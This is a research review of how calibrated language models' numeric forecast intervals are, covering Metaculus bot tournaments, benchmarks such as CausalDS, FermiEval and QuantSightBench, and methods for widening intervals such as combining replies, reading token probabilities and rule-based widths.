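Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems, or "bots", forecast future events. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their track records, answer some of the same questions. Forecasters submit a full probability distribution for each numeric question, such as the average American gasoline price in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon.

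Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another, then compares the probabilities that the two teams assigned to the actual outcome. If an event occurs, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). A positive score means that the bots did better. If the bots' probability was 60% and the professionals' was 75%, the score would be −22. For numeric questions, the formula uses the height of each team's probability curve at the true value instead.

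| Season | Numeric questions | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 20 | −8.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 21 | −23.2 |
| Spring 2026 | 21 | +3.5 |

Wilson and Bash reported the first of these results for Metaculus, from the first season with numeric questions. Metaculus found that the bots did poorly on numeric questions in the following quarter, but drew level or moved slightly ahead in the spring of 2026. Their scores on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions that spring were still slightly negative. Luck could account for much of the change in their numeric scores, since there are only about 20 numeric questions a season. Metaculus gives no confidence intervals for the average scores because the scores are too far from a normal distribution.

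The bots' improvement is good evidence that they have become more accurate, but little evidence about whether their intervals are wide enough. A team can lose points because its curve is too narrow, too wide or in the wrong place, and the score alone doesn't show which. Suppose the professionals' curve is normal and exactly right, and the bots' curve has the same centre. The formula, applied to the heights of the curves, gives the bots an average of about −23 whether their curve has two-thirds of the right spread or 1.8 times it. Their 90% intervals would contain the outcome about 72% of the time in the first case and over 99% in the second.

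Combining the bots' forecasts also hides how narrow the individual ones are. For numeric questions, Metaculus averages the team members' probability curves. If one bot is nearly certain that a number lies between 40 and 50 and another that it lies between 60 and 70, the averaged curve covers both ranges. A team of overconfident bots that disagree can therefore produce a well-calibrated forecast. The professionals' team forecasts benefit from the same averaging, but perhaps less, since the professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts.

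Two features of the platform make numeric scores even harder to interpret. Its software rejects forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's allowed range, so the worst numeric forecasts never receive a score. Metaculus says its website stops humans from entering such forecasts too. Some bot makers also found a way to raise their scores without forecasting better. When a question's answer had to be a whole number, they put all their probability on whole numbers, which humans using the website could not easily do. The comparison in Metaculus' spring 2026 analysis covers only the 21 continuous questions, after the organisers converted some of the others to a format that removes this advantage.

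### What bot makers report

Some of the failures with numbers that bot builders describe are unrelated to overconfidence. One builder told Metaculus in 2025 that the team's biggest loss came from confusing millions with single units. Another found that about 30% of individual runs on numeric and multiple-choice questions failed, usually because the model gave percentiles in the wrong order, such as a 90th percentile with a smaller value than a lower percentile. A third said that adding warnings about overconfidence and long tails to the prompt had helped.

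Metaculus's review of its own analyses up to May 2026 describes another unit error, which lost one bot 80 points on a single question. Several successful bot makers also complained about how the standard Metaculus bot handles numeric questions. One got better results after asking the model for a mean and standard deviation instead of percentiles. These reports come from individual competitors, mostly without controlled tests, but the repeated unit errors support the suspicion that the same problem affects QuantSightBench's largest quantities.

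The review also describes a correction that Metaculus fitted to past forecasts. It slightly improved the bots' scores on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but the review gives no such result for numeric ones. Metaculus has the bots' full numeric distributions and the outcomes, so measuring how often their 90% ranges contained the truth should be straightforward. It invites researchers to request its data, which seems the easiest way to get coverage figures from live forecasts for many models at once.

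### Newer models

DeepSeek V4 Pro seems to be the newest model with published coverage for numeric forecasts. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Opus 4.6 on questions that resolved the next day. The system wrote new questions each day from 125 news websites, so the answers did not exist when the models made their forecasts. The main results for numeric questions are weighted interval scores, which combine interval scores at several levels with the error of the median, so they do not show coverage or width separately.

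These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in five different systems for searching and reasoning. Four had relative scores between 0.87 and 0.92, where lower is better, and the fifth scored 4.15. A few very large misses could explain the gap, as could a fault in how the fifth system reported numbers.

Chen and colleagues' own system had the best (lowest) score with GPT-5.6 Sol and with Qwen3.8-Max, and they conclude that its intervals were "tighter" than those of the strongest competitor. But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean tighter intervals, because a system can also lower its score by moving its intervals closer to the truth, or by widening them enough to avoid large penalties for misses.

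## Do models miss because the interval is too short or because it is in the wrong place?

When models calculate intervals from data, most misses happen because the interval is too short. In *CausalDS*, 72.5% of the 1,358 intervals that missed the true size of a causal effect had an acceptable centre, though the rule for "acceptable" was lenient. When models estimate from memory, their centres can be far off in a consistent direction.

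### Why the cause matters

Widening an interval leaves its centre where it is. For an interval with centre *c* and half-width *h*, the widening factor that just reaches the true value *y* is

$$k = \frac{|y - c|}{h}.$$

Widening intervals works well against many near misses but badly against a few distant ones. If a model gives the range [80, 120] and the true value is 130, widening the range around its centre of 100 by a factor of 1.5 is enough to include it. If the true value is 400, the factor has to be 15, and the new range runs from −200 to 400, which is useless for most purposes. A correction also has to widen the good intervals, because nobody knows in advance which ones will miss.

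If the centres are off in the same direction, moving them corrects the error with less width than widening the intervals. On Hobor and colleagues' American health questions, the median guess was 18.0% and the median true value was 40.3%. A symmetric interval around that guess that reaches the true value also extends down to −4.3%, so half of the extra width is on the wrong side. But adding 22 points to every guess would make the estimates for rare conditions far too high. The models' guesses beat a fixed answer of 50% on 97.5% of questions about conditions that affected less than 20% of people, but on only 57.8% of questions about conditions that affected more than half. Part of that gap arises because 50% is a very poor guess for a rare condition and a decent one for a common condition.

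A single miss doesn't show whether the interval was too short or in the wrong place. If the interval is [80, 120] and the truth is 130, the centre was 30 too low, but a model that can be off by that much should also have given a wider interval. To sort misses into the two groups, researchers have to decide how far off the centre can be before an interval counts as misplaced, and the share of misses in each group depends on that choice.

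### Intervals calculated from data

*CausalDS* gave twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, short stories about cause and effect with tables of data. The models wrote and ran their own code, then submitted an estimate of an effect and a 95% interval. The researchers knew the true effects because they had generated the data from their own equations. Of 2,231 usable intervals, 39% contained the true effect. About nine in ten of the usable intervals came from the harder of two exams, where 37% contained the true effect, compared with 56% on the "realistic" exam.

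| Type of miss | Number | Share of misses | Median widening factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable centre, interval too short | 984 | 72.5% | 2.7 |
| Bad centre | 371 | 27.3% | 7.1 |
| All misses | 1,358 | 100% | 3.6 |

(In the remaining three cases, the estimate was acceptable but the interval was lopsided around it.)

Half of the intervals that missed the true effect would have contained it if they had been 3.6 times as wide. Widening every interval by that factor would raise coverage from 39% to about 70%, still far below 95%. It would also make many intervals wider than they need to be, since half of those that already contained the true effect would still have contained it at 44% of their width.

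A centre counted as acceptable if its "relative error" was at most 0.25. The benchmark seems to calculate this by dividing the error by one plus the size of the true effect, as it does in its scores, so an acceptable centre can be more than 25% away from the true effect. On one question, the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate is 86% too small, and Fable called the effect "essentially null", but its relative error by this measure is only 0.09, so the centre passes. Any estimate between about −0.40 and 0.16 would have passed, including some with the wrong sign.

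The 72.5% therefore includes misses that most analysts would blame on the estimate. A somewhat lower limit would probably not change the split much, since the typical error in this group was about 0.07 on the same scale. Dividing by the true effect alone could change the split a lot, because small effects would then need much more accurate estimates.

All eight leading models missed on this question in every run, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The data contained only noisy measurements of an important variable, and such noise tends to pull an estimated relationship towards zero. The models' intervals didn't account for this. In 95% of the leading models' failed analyses, the code calculated a bootstrap interval, a Wald interval or both. To calculate a bootstrap interval, the program resamples the rows of the table many times, repeats the estimate on each sample, and keeps the middle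 95% of the results. A Wald interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. Both methods measure how much an estimate varies between samples, so neither accounts for a bias that noise causes in every sample.

This suggests that many of the intervals were too short because the models followed a textbook method, and that a human analyst using the same method would have missed too. The method can't be the whole explanation, since the successful analyses used it about as often. In 40% of the failed analyses, the model mentioned measurement error or a related problem, but its interval was still too short or in the wrong place.

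Coverage fell from 79% with clean data to 29% with the worst measurements. The share of misses where the interval was centred in the wrong place rose from zero to 39%, so widening is a less suitable remedy when the data are poor. However, the 79% figure is unreliable because it may come from only two questions. The 15 misses with clean data imply about 70 intervals, which is roughly what twelve models with three runs each would produce from two questions.

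The models also differed greatly. GLM 5.3 had the best coverage, and its intervals that missed despite acceptable centres needed widening by a median factor of 1.8. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B had the worst coverage and needed factors between 6 and 8. GPT-6 Astra was in between, with 46% coverage. A single factor for all twelve models would be too large for some and far too small for others.

The same model can get very different interval scores when it repeats the same analysis. On the realistic exam, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.96 counting only its best run on each interval question and 3.22 counting only its worst, while its errors on single-number questions hardly changed between runs. Part of this contrast comes from the heavy penalty for misses, since a small shift in an interval can leave the truth outside it. But on the hard exam, GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.5 with its best runs and 121 with its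 worst, so at least one interval must have been extremely wide or extremely far from the truth, and no sensible widening factor could fix that.

### Do models widen their intervals when asked for more certainty?

If a model's belief about a number follows a normal curve, its 99% interval should be 1.57 times as wide as its 90% interval. But coverage in FermiEval and in the tests by Bahaj and colleagues hardly changed with the requested level. FermiEval required ranges in whole powers of ten, which may have hidden some smaller widening. The tests by Bahaj and colleagues had no such restriction, so it can't explain their result.

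Qin and Andriushchenko tested three larger models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They gave the models background information for each forecast and asked for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. All three models gave wider intervals at higher confidence levels, but not wide enough, and coverage fell further short of the requested level as that level rose.

Because the shortfall grew with the confidence level, the models' intervals were not just too narrow by a constant proportion. If a model's intervals were always 60% as wide as they should be and its errors followed a normal curve, coverage would be 56% at the 80% level, 68% at 90% and 76% at 95%, so the shortfall would shrink from 24 points to 19. A factor that fixes a model's 80% intervals will therefore probably be too small for its 95% intervals.

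Qin and Andriushchenko also report that the interval scores of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 improved at higher confidence levels. This is surprising, because the penalty for each unit of a miss is four times as large at 95% as at 80%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with normally distributed forecasts would score a third worse at 95%. For the models to score better, their average miss would have to shrink by more than three-quarters, which is hard to reconcile with the growing shortfall. Perhaps the researchers applied the same penalty at every level.

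Naming a probability level in the prompt improves coverage. GPT-5.4's intervals contained 68.2% of outcomes when the prompt mentioned no probability and 75.3% when it requested 90%. Claude Opus 4.6's coverage rose from 67.0% to 73.6%. Models therefore seem to respond to "90%" as a general cue for caution, without adjusting the width properly to the number.

### Are intervals wider when the error is larger?

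A widening factor works best if a model already gives wider intervals on questions where its estimates are worse. The factor then only has to correct the overall scale.

Qin and Andriushchenko found that relative width rose with relative error for all the models they tested, though much more reliably for some than for others. But they divided both width and error by the true value, which can produce a correlation by itself. For example, if a model answers [80, 120] to two questions whose true values are 50 and 200, the relative widths are 0.8 and 0.2, and the relative errors are 1.0 and 0.5. Width appears to rise with error, although the model gave the same range both times. Dividing by the centre of the interval would avoid this.

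In *CausalDS*, intervals that contained the true effect were wider than those that missed it, at the same quality of measurement. With the worst measurements, the median widths, adjusted for the size of the effect, were 0.165 for hits and 0.098 for misses. With the next-worst, they were 0.062 and 0.048. This is weak evidence that the models' interval widths track their errors, because wider intervals would contain the true effect more often even if the widths were random. Intervals were also two to three times as wide with the worst measurements as with the next-worst, which shows more clearly that width responded to difficulty. Even so, only 29% of the intervals with the worst measurements contained the true effect.

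Models can also widen their intervals on questions where the extra width doesn't bring the true value inside. Hobor and colleagues found that when models reasoned for longer, they gave wider intervals relative to their estimates, but coverage did not change significantly. Some models also answered more questions at higher reasoning effort. If the additional questions were hard, the intervals for them could have raised the average width without improving coverage, so this result doesn't prove that the extra width was useless.

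### A theory of truncated belief

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation for why coverage barely rises with the requested confidence level. They suppose that a model has a probability distribution over possible answers, but that each reply draws on only a random slice of it. The slice contains a share β of the total probability, and the model treats it as the whole distribution.

Suppose β is 0.65 and the slice starts at the 20% quantile of the full belief, so that it ends at the 85% quantile. For a 90% interval, the model cuts 5% of the slice from each end. This is 3.25 percentage points of the full belief, so the interval runs from the 23.25% quantile to the 81.75% quantile and contains 58.5% of the full belief. Wherever the slice starts, the interval contains β − αβ, or β(1 − α), of the full belief. If that belief is sound, meaning that a range with 58.5% of its probability contains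 the truth 58.5% of the time, then

$$\text{expected coverage} = \beta(1 - \alpha).$$

(One line in the paper's appendix has (1 − α)/β instead. This must be a misprint, because it can exceed 1.)

According to this formula, coverage levels off at β as the requested level approaches 100%. GPT-4o-mini's coverage in FermiEval was 64% at the 99% level, which gives β = 0.64/0.99, or about 0.65. The table compares the theory's predictions for the other two levels with those of two simpler explanations.

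| | 90% requested | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed coverage | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| Random slice, β = 0.65 | 58% | 61% | 64% |
| Model ignores the level | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Normal curve, always too narrow by the same proportion | 44% | 51% | 64% |

The theory fits the data much better than the last explanation, which predicts a steep rise. It fits slightly worse than the assumption that the model ignores the confidence level, but each observed figure has a standard error of about two points, so these data can't distinguish between the two. Confidence levels of 50% or 60% would provide a better test, because the theory predicts coverage of only 32% to 39% there.

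Bahaj and colleagues' results at the 60% level don't fit the theory well. Since β can't exceed 1, coverage at that level should be at most 60%, but GPT-4o-mini's was 69% on the MMLU exam questions. On medical questions, its coverage was 60% at both the 60% and the 95% level. β would have to be 1 at the 60% level and 0.63 at the 95% level, but the theory treats it as constant for a given model and question. The formula assumes smooth beliefs, so it doesn't apply when a model has worked out the exact answer, which may explain some of the mismatch.

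Repeated answers allow another test of the theory. If each reply shows a different random slice of the full belief, several replies together should cover much more of it than one does. Epstein and colleagues base a correction on this idea. Bahaj and colleagues took three replies to each question and combined them into one interval, from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. Under the theory, the starting points of three slices span (1 − β)/2 of the full belief on average, so combining the replies raises expected coverage by that amount. The table shows this calculation for GPT-4o-mini's 95% intervals, with β fitted separately to each set of questions.

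| Questions | One reply | Three replies, predicted | Three replies, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finance | 21% | 60% | 36% |
| Medical exams | 60% | 79% | 71% |
| MMLU | 67% | 82% | 76% |

Combining the three replies helped, but much less than the theory predicts, especially for finance. The replies were too similar to be independent slices of a sound belief. Either the slices are not random, or the full belief is in the wrong place, in which case all the replies can miss at once.

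The theory's weakest part is its assumption that the model's full belief is sound, and coverage figures from single replies can't test it. If the full belief is too narrow or badly centred, β would have to be larger than 0.65 to produce the same 64% coverage. Epstein and colleagues provide some direct evidence by asking GPT-4o-mini for a single power of ten and recording the probabilities it assigned to different numbers as the start of its reply. They then built a set of numbers, adding the most likely first, until the total probability reached the requested level. These sets contained the answer 85% of the time at the 90% level, 89% at 95% and 90% at 99%. The stated intervals contained it only 59% to 64% of the time, so the model seems to have a broader belief than it reports. But even allowing for some errors in the answer key, that broader belief isn't sound either, because the 99% sets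 missed 10% of the time.

### Other explanations

Epstein and colleagues also suggest that reasoning narrows a model's intervals. To estimate the weight of all the ants on Earth, a model might pick single figures for the number of ants and the weight of each. Its final range then reflects little of the uncertainty in either figure. This is plausible, but it can't be the main cause everywhere, because Hobor and colleagues' models without reasoning were just as overconfident, and step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage on MMLU. In that case, the benefit of better answers must have outweighed any narrowing.

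Post-training may contribute too. In this stage, developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automated graders prefer. If graders prefer narrow ranges to wide ones, or reward only correct final answers, this training does little to teach models to express doubt. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and less well afterwards.

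GPT-4o-mini had also gone through post-training, yet the probabilities behind its replies gave much better coverage than its stated intervals. If post-training causes the poor coverage, it may have affected the ranges a model states more than the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. The three open-source models that Epstein and colleagues tested were all tuned for chat or instructions, so their results can't show whether this is true. A direct test would compare the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers before and after post-training, on the same questions, and then check whether the final model's stated intervals are narrower than the intervals implied by both sets of probabilities.

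## Can better questions or repeated sampling widen intervals without past answers?

Better questions and repeated sampling can widen intervals, but so far not by enough. Changes to the prompt usually raise coverage by less than ten points, and several make no measurable difference. Merging many replies into one wide interval raised coverage more in tests on GPT-4o-mini, as did reading the probabilities behind a reply instead of asking for a range. Both methods still fell short of the nominal level, but they need no calibration set, so people can use them on topics where they have no past questions with known answers.

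### Naming the level

The easiest method is to state a probability in the prompt, which raised coverage on forecasts by about seven percentage points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Qin and Andriushchenko found that interval scores improved more, with the average on the log scale falling by more than a third for both models, from 11.44 to 7.32 for GPT-5.4 and from 10.71 to 7.00 for Opus 4.6.

Naming the level probably also shrank or removed some very distant misses, perhaps including unit errors, because near misses can't explain a drop that large. If all of GPT-5.4's improvement came from the extra 7% of questions where its interval now contained the outcome, the old intervals for those questions must have missed by a factor of about 18 on average.

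The coverage figures for QuantSightBench's main test already include this gain, so it cannot be added to them again. Asking for a higher confidence level than the one you want does not reliably raise coverage further.

### More reasoning

Qin and Andriushchenko also varied how long four models reasoned before answering. The models had background text for each forecast but no search tool.

| Model | Coverage at low effort | Medium | High |
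|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Only Opus's gain is clearly larger than chance would explain, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Opus's interval score also improved, from 7.45 to 6.74.

Hobor and colleagues found no significant change in coverage with reasoning effort on their population statistics. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Hobor and colleagues pooled nine reasoning models. If one model gained seven points and the rest gained nothing, the pooled figure would rise by less than one point. Skipped questions may also hide some of the benefit of reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% of questions at low effort but answered all of them at high effort, so if it skipped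 the hard ones, its measured coverage at low effort was too high.

Whether reasoning helps probably also depends on the kind of question, because reasoning can help a model combine facts in a background text but can't supply a health statistic the model never learned. Bahaj and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, coverage of its 95% intervals rose from 67% to 80% on MMLU exam questions and from 60% to 68% on medical exams, but only from 21% to 22% on company finance, where the model probably lacked the reports it needed. The weaker GPT-3.5-turbo gained almost nothing on any set of questions. Renda and colleagues saw no consequential effect from changing o4-mini's reasoning effort on questions much like those of Hobor and colleagues.

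### Background text and search

QuantSightBench tests models with only the question, with added background information, and with the ability to search the collection of news articles. Qin and Andriushchenko report that background text generally improved both coverage and interval scores, and that search improved them further, mostly for weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2.

Search doesn't seem to have improved coverage for some of the stronger models. GPT-5.1 had 74.6% coverage with search and 76% to 78% with background text alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 68.0% with search and 70% to 73% without it. These gaps are small enough that chance could explain much of them. Part of the weaker models' gain may come from finding answers that newspapers had already printed, which wouldn't help with a real forecast.

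Web search can also make estimates worse. Hobor and colleagues tested four models on 25 questions from each of the study's datasets, allowing up to five web searches per question. Search brought the estimate closer to the truth than the same model's answer from memory in only 39.8% of comparisons, and in 25% of those on the American health survey. With search, Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's fell by about half, but this comparison covers only 32 questions and the drop could be due to chance.

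Hobor and colleagues think search disrupts models that already know the subject well. The choice of questions may matter as much. They tried to ask about figures that nobody had published, so a search could find only related figures, such as a rate for a different year or age group, which a model might then trust too much. The trial measured the error of the central estimate, not coverage. But coverage falls if the centre moves away from the truth and the width stays the same, so it would be unwise to assume that search makes intervals safer.

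### Changing the form of the answer

Renda and colleagues compared three ways for a model to describe its belief. The model either chose a type of distribution and set its parameters, gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, or gave a mean and a standard deviation. They tested these on o4-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, and found no consequential effect on accuracy or calibration. Changing the system prompt or the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are, also made little difference.

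This is moderately strong evidence that changing the format won't help much. The percentile and mean prompts also included an instruction to consider "plausible edge cases", which is standard advice for overconfident people, but it did not help noticeably. The test also gives little support to the Metaculus competitor who reported better results with a mean and standard deviation than with percentiles. However, all three prompts explained that the uncertainty should be about the population figure, so the test can't show how much coverage a model loses when a prompt asks for a "95% confidence interval" without that explanation.

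Renda and colleagues did not try one format that works well on people. In *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (2010), the psychologists Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge divided the range of possible answers into bins and asked people for the probability of each bin. They called this SPIES, for subjective probability interval estimates. The researcher, not the forecaster, then calculates the interval from these probabilities.

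Suppose a forecaster is estimating what percentage of a country's adults smoke, and assigns these probabilities to ten equal bins from 0–10% up to 90–100%: 2, 8, 20, 30, 20, 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1%. A 90% interval leaves out 5% of the probability at each end. The lowest bin holds 2%, so the other 3% comes from the second bin, and the lower bound is about 14%. The top three bins hold exactly 5%, so the upper bound is 70%. If asked directly for an interval, the same forecaster might well have given a narrower one, such as 25% to 50%.

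In three experiments, SPIES significantly reduced people's overconfidence. People who had used the bins also gave better ordinary 90% ranges afterwards, which suggests that the bins made them think of outcomes they would otherwise have ignored. However, someone has to choose the range that the bins cover, which is easy for a percentage but hard for the revenue of an obscure company. A badly chosen range could give away the answer or exclude it.

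There seem to be no published tests of SPIES on language models. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models revise probabilities, reviews the nearest equivalents, in which a model lists several possible answers with a probability for each. One team found that this reduced calibration error. Another tested GPT-4 with four candidate answers instead of one and found better calibration on two sets of questions but worse on a third. These questions had verbal answers, so the results are only weak evidence about ranges. SPIES takes little effort to try, and it would be worth comparing it directly with ordinary 90% intervals on existing benchmarks.

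### Combining several replies

A model asked the same question several times gives somewhat different intervals. Bahaj and colleagues tried several ways to merge GPT-4o-mini's intervals. The table shows coverage at the 95% level with three replies per question, except in the last row, which uses nine replies drawn from all five confidence levels.

| Method | Company finance | Medical exams | MMLU |
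|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| Average of the bounds | 22% | 57% | 64% |
| Average, wider intervals count more | 23% | 56% | 56% |
| Average, narrower intervals count more | 19% | 50% | 43% |
| Model picks the best of the three | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| Model proposes a new interval | 17% | 50% | 60% |
| Union of three | 36% | 71% | 76% |
| Union of nine | 55% | 82% | 85% |

Averaging the bounds of repeated replies does not help because the result is only as wide as a typical reply, and one bad reply can pull it away from the truth. Suppose the truth is 47 and the replies are [40, 50], [44, 54] and [90, 100]. Two of the three contain the truth, but their average, [58, 68], does not. Taking the median of each bound avoids this problem and gives [44, 54], but that interval is no wider than the replies.

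Bahaj and colleagues also tried self-refinement. They showed GPT-4o-mini its three earlier replies, presented as the answers of "a group of people", and asked it to choose the most likely one and propose a better one. Its choices were no better than a reply picked at random, and its new intervals were worse by four to ten points. This may be because asking for the most likely answer led the model to narrow the range around the replies that agreed. Psychologists have found that people's estimates improve when they see what others answered, but here all the answers came from the same model, so they contained much less new information.

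The union runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound, so its coverage can never be lower than that of any reply in it. The gains in coverage are large, but the added width may be large too. In the example above, the union is [40, 100], six times as wide as each reply. Bahaj and colleagues give no interval scores, so their results can't show whether the extra coverage was worth the extra width. The union also keeps growing as replies are added, and nothing indicates when it has reached a nominal level such as 90%.

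Epstein and colleagues propose a rule that depends on the intended confidence level. You ask for the same 1 − α interval many times, then take the α/2 quantile of the lower bounds and the 1 − α/2 quantile of the upper bounds. For 90% intervals, these are the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds.

The rule comes from their theory that each reply draws on a random slice of the model's full belief, containing a share β of its probability. Let *F* be the full belief's cumulative distribution, and let reply *i* use the slice that starts at quantile *I*ᵢ, which is uniform between 0 and 1 − β. The reply's lower bound *L*ᵢ cuts α/2 of the slice, and the rule then takes the α/2 quantile of these bounds:

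$$F(L_i) = I_i + \frac{\alpha\beta}{2},$$

$$F(\hat L) = \frac{\alpha}{2}(1-\beta) + \frac{\alpha\beta}{2} = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

The combined lower bound is therefore the α/2 quantile of the full belief, and the same argument works for the upper bound. β cancels, so nobody has to estimate it from past answers.

If the theory were right, the method would need fairly few replies at the 90% level. With β = 0.65 and 20 replies, the lower bound would fall at the 5% quantile, give or take about 1.7 percentage points. (The paper's formula for this error uses 1 − β where it should use (1 − β)², so it overstates the error.) Higher levels would need more replies. At 99%, the target is the 0.5% quantile, but the lowest of 20 lower bounds would fall at about the 2% quantile on average, so the interval would contain only 96% of the full belief.

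Epstein and colleagues report no experiment with this rule. It would probably raise coverage less than intended, because the union of three replies raised it by much less than the theory predicts. The researchers also describe asking for many single answers at several sampling temperatures and choosing the temperature at which the spread of answers gives the right coverage. They dropped the idea because of the cost of sampling, and it would have needed questions with known answers anyway.

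### Reading the probabilities behind the reply

A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Epstein and colleagues used these probabilities to build their sets of likely answers to the FermiEval questions. They took GPT-4o-mini's 20 most likely first tokens, kept only the numbers, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. The result resembles SPIES with one bin for each power of ten, except that the model doesn't have to write out the probabilities.

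The sets had higher coverage than the stated intervals, by 22 points at the 90% level and 26 points at the 99% level. This is the largest gain from any method here that uses only one reply.

The interval scores were less impressive than the coverage results, worsening from 27.9 to 33.3 at the 90% level and improving from 238 to 191 at 99%. Part of the reason may be that coverage and the score use different intervals. Epstein and colleagues measured coverage by checking whether the answer was in the set, but they calculated the score from the whole range between the set's smallest and largest numbers. A set containing 3, 4 and 12 therefore counts as an interval nine powers of ten wide. They also used 500 training questions to adjust the spread of the probabilities before scoring, so the scored version depends on past answers.

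Negative powers may be another problem. OpenAI's models normally treat a minus sign as a separate token, so the first token of "−6" would contain the sign but not the digit. If the researchers didn't correct for this, the method could never cover an answer such as 10⁻⁶, and some of its misses would be very large.

The method also applies only in narrow cases. Epstein and colleagues could apply it only to GPT-4o-mini because the other companies' interfaces did not expose enough probabilities. It works on powers of ten because each fits in one token, whereas a salary or population takes several. And the model has to answer without reasoning first.

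In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) avoid the problem of long numbers by using the model's internal activations. They gave Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, series of numbers to continue. For each series, they recorded the activations before the model wrote anything, and sampled 100 continuations. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict quantiles of the 100 samples from the activations alone.

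On new synthetic series, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's samples. On real data, such as air passenger numbers and US births, they contained 88.5% when the probe had been trained on other series from the same datasets, 82% when the datasets were new to it, and 68% when it had been trained only on synthetic series.

These figures measure how well the probe imitates the model, not how often its intervals contain the true value. If 90% of the model's samples lie between 40 and 50 and the true next value is 60, a probe that returns [40, 50] scores perfectly even though its interval misses the true value. A perfect probe would therefore reproduce the model's overconfidence. Piskorz and colleagues compared the probe with true values only for single-number predictions, where it was about as accurate as the model.

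The probe could still replace sampling with less computation, since its estimate of the mean was about as accurate as an average of 20 to 25 samples. And a model's samples may be more spread out than the range it states, as GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities were. But someone would have to check against real outcomes whether intervals built this way contain the truth often enough. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which companies do not normally give for their leading models.

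### Setting widths by rule

Another option is to calculate the width from labels the model gives the evidence, instead of asking the model for a width. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a model read one piece of evidence at a time, extract a number and label the evidence. A fixed table then turns the labels into a standard deviation, as a fraction of the evidence's numerical scale. The fraction starts at 0.08 if the evidence measures the target directly, 0.18 if it measures something related, and 0.45 if it is only context. The program multiplies this by further factors, such as 0.80 for the best class of source and 1.20 for weak evidence. The final fraction can be as low as 0.03 for a fresh, direct figure from an excellent source, and above 0.9 for vague context from a poor one.

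The program treats each piece of evidence, and a starting estimate based on past data or the model's background knowledge, as a normal curve and combines them by Bayes' rule. If the starting estimate has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and evidence *i* has μᵢ and σᵢ, then the result has

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2\left(\frac{\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2} + \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

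Suppose the starting estimate is 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and two reports give 110 and 120, each with a standard deviation of 10. The combined estimate is 113 with a standard deviation of 6.7, so the 90% interval is about 102 to 124.

The formula does not account for disagreement between sources, which is one of the best signs that an interval should be wide. If the reports in this example had given 60 and 170 instead, the formula would return the same interval, although neither number is near it. Each additional source also narrows the interval, which is right only if the sources are independent. LEAP therefore keeps only one item from each group that relies on the same original source. It also has the model read each item several times and increases the standard deviation if the readings differ.

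Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested LEAP on numerical questions with five models. For every model, LEAP's distributions scored better than the ranges the same model gave after reading all the evidence at once. The score was a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which penalizes a distribution for lying far from the true value or being needlessly wide. The improvement was smallest for DeepSeek v3.2, whose score fell from 0.259 to 0.258, and largest for GPT-5.4-mini, whose score fell from 0.541 to 0.020.

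There were only 52 numerical questions, and the results don't include interval coverage. GPT-5.4-mini's gain is so large that better widths are unlikely to be the main cause. LEAP discards any number more than four standard deviations from a starting estimate based on past data. This would catch many unit errors, and even a few such errors could have ruined the ordinary forecasts. A fairer test of the table would keep LEAP's centres and compare its widths with the model's own. The researchers fixed the table's numbers before the final evaluation, so they did not tune them to the test questions, but there is no particular reason to expect 0.08 to be right for both inflation and football attendances.

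### Training on a score

Developers could also train a model to give intervals that contain the true answer as often as stated. Training needs many questions with known answers, but people could then use the model without collecting any of their own. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest the log interval score as a training reward but did not test it. There seem to be no published coverage results for a model trained this way.

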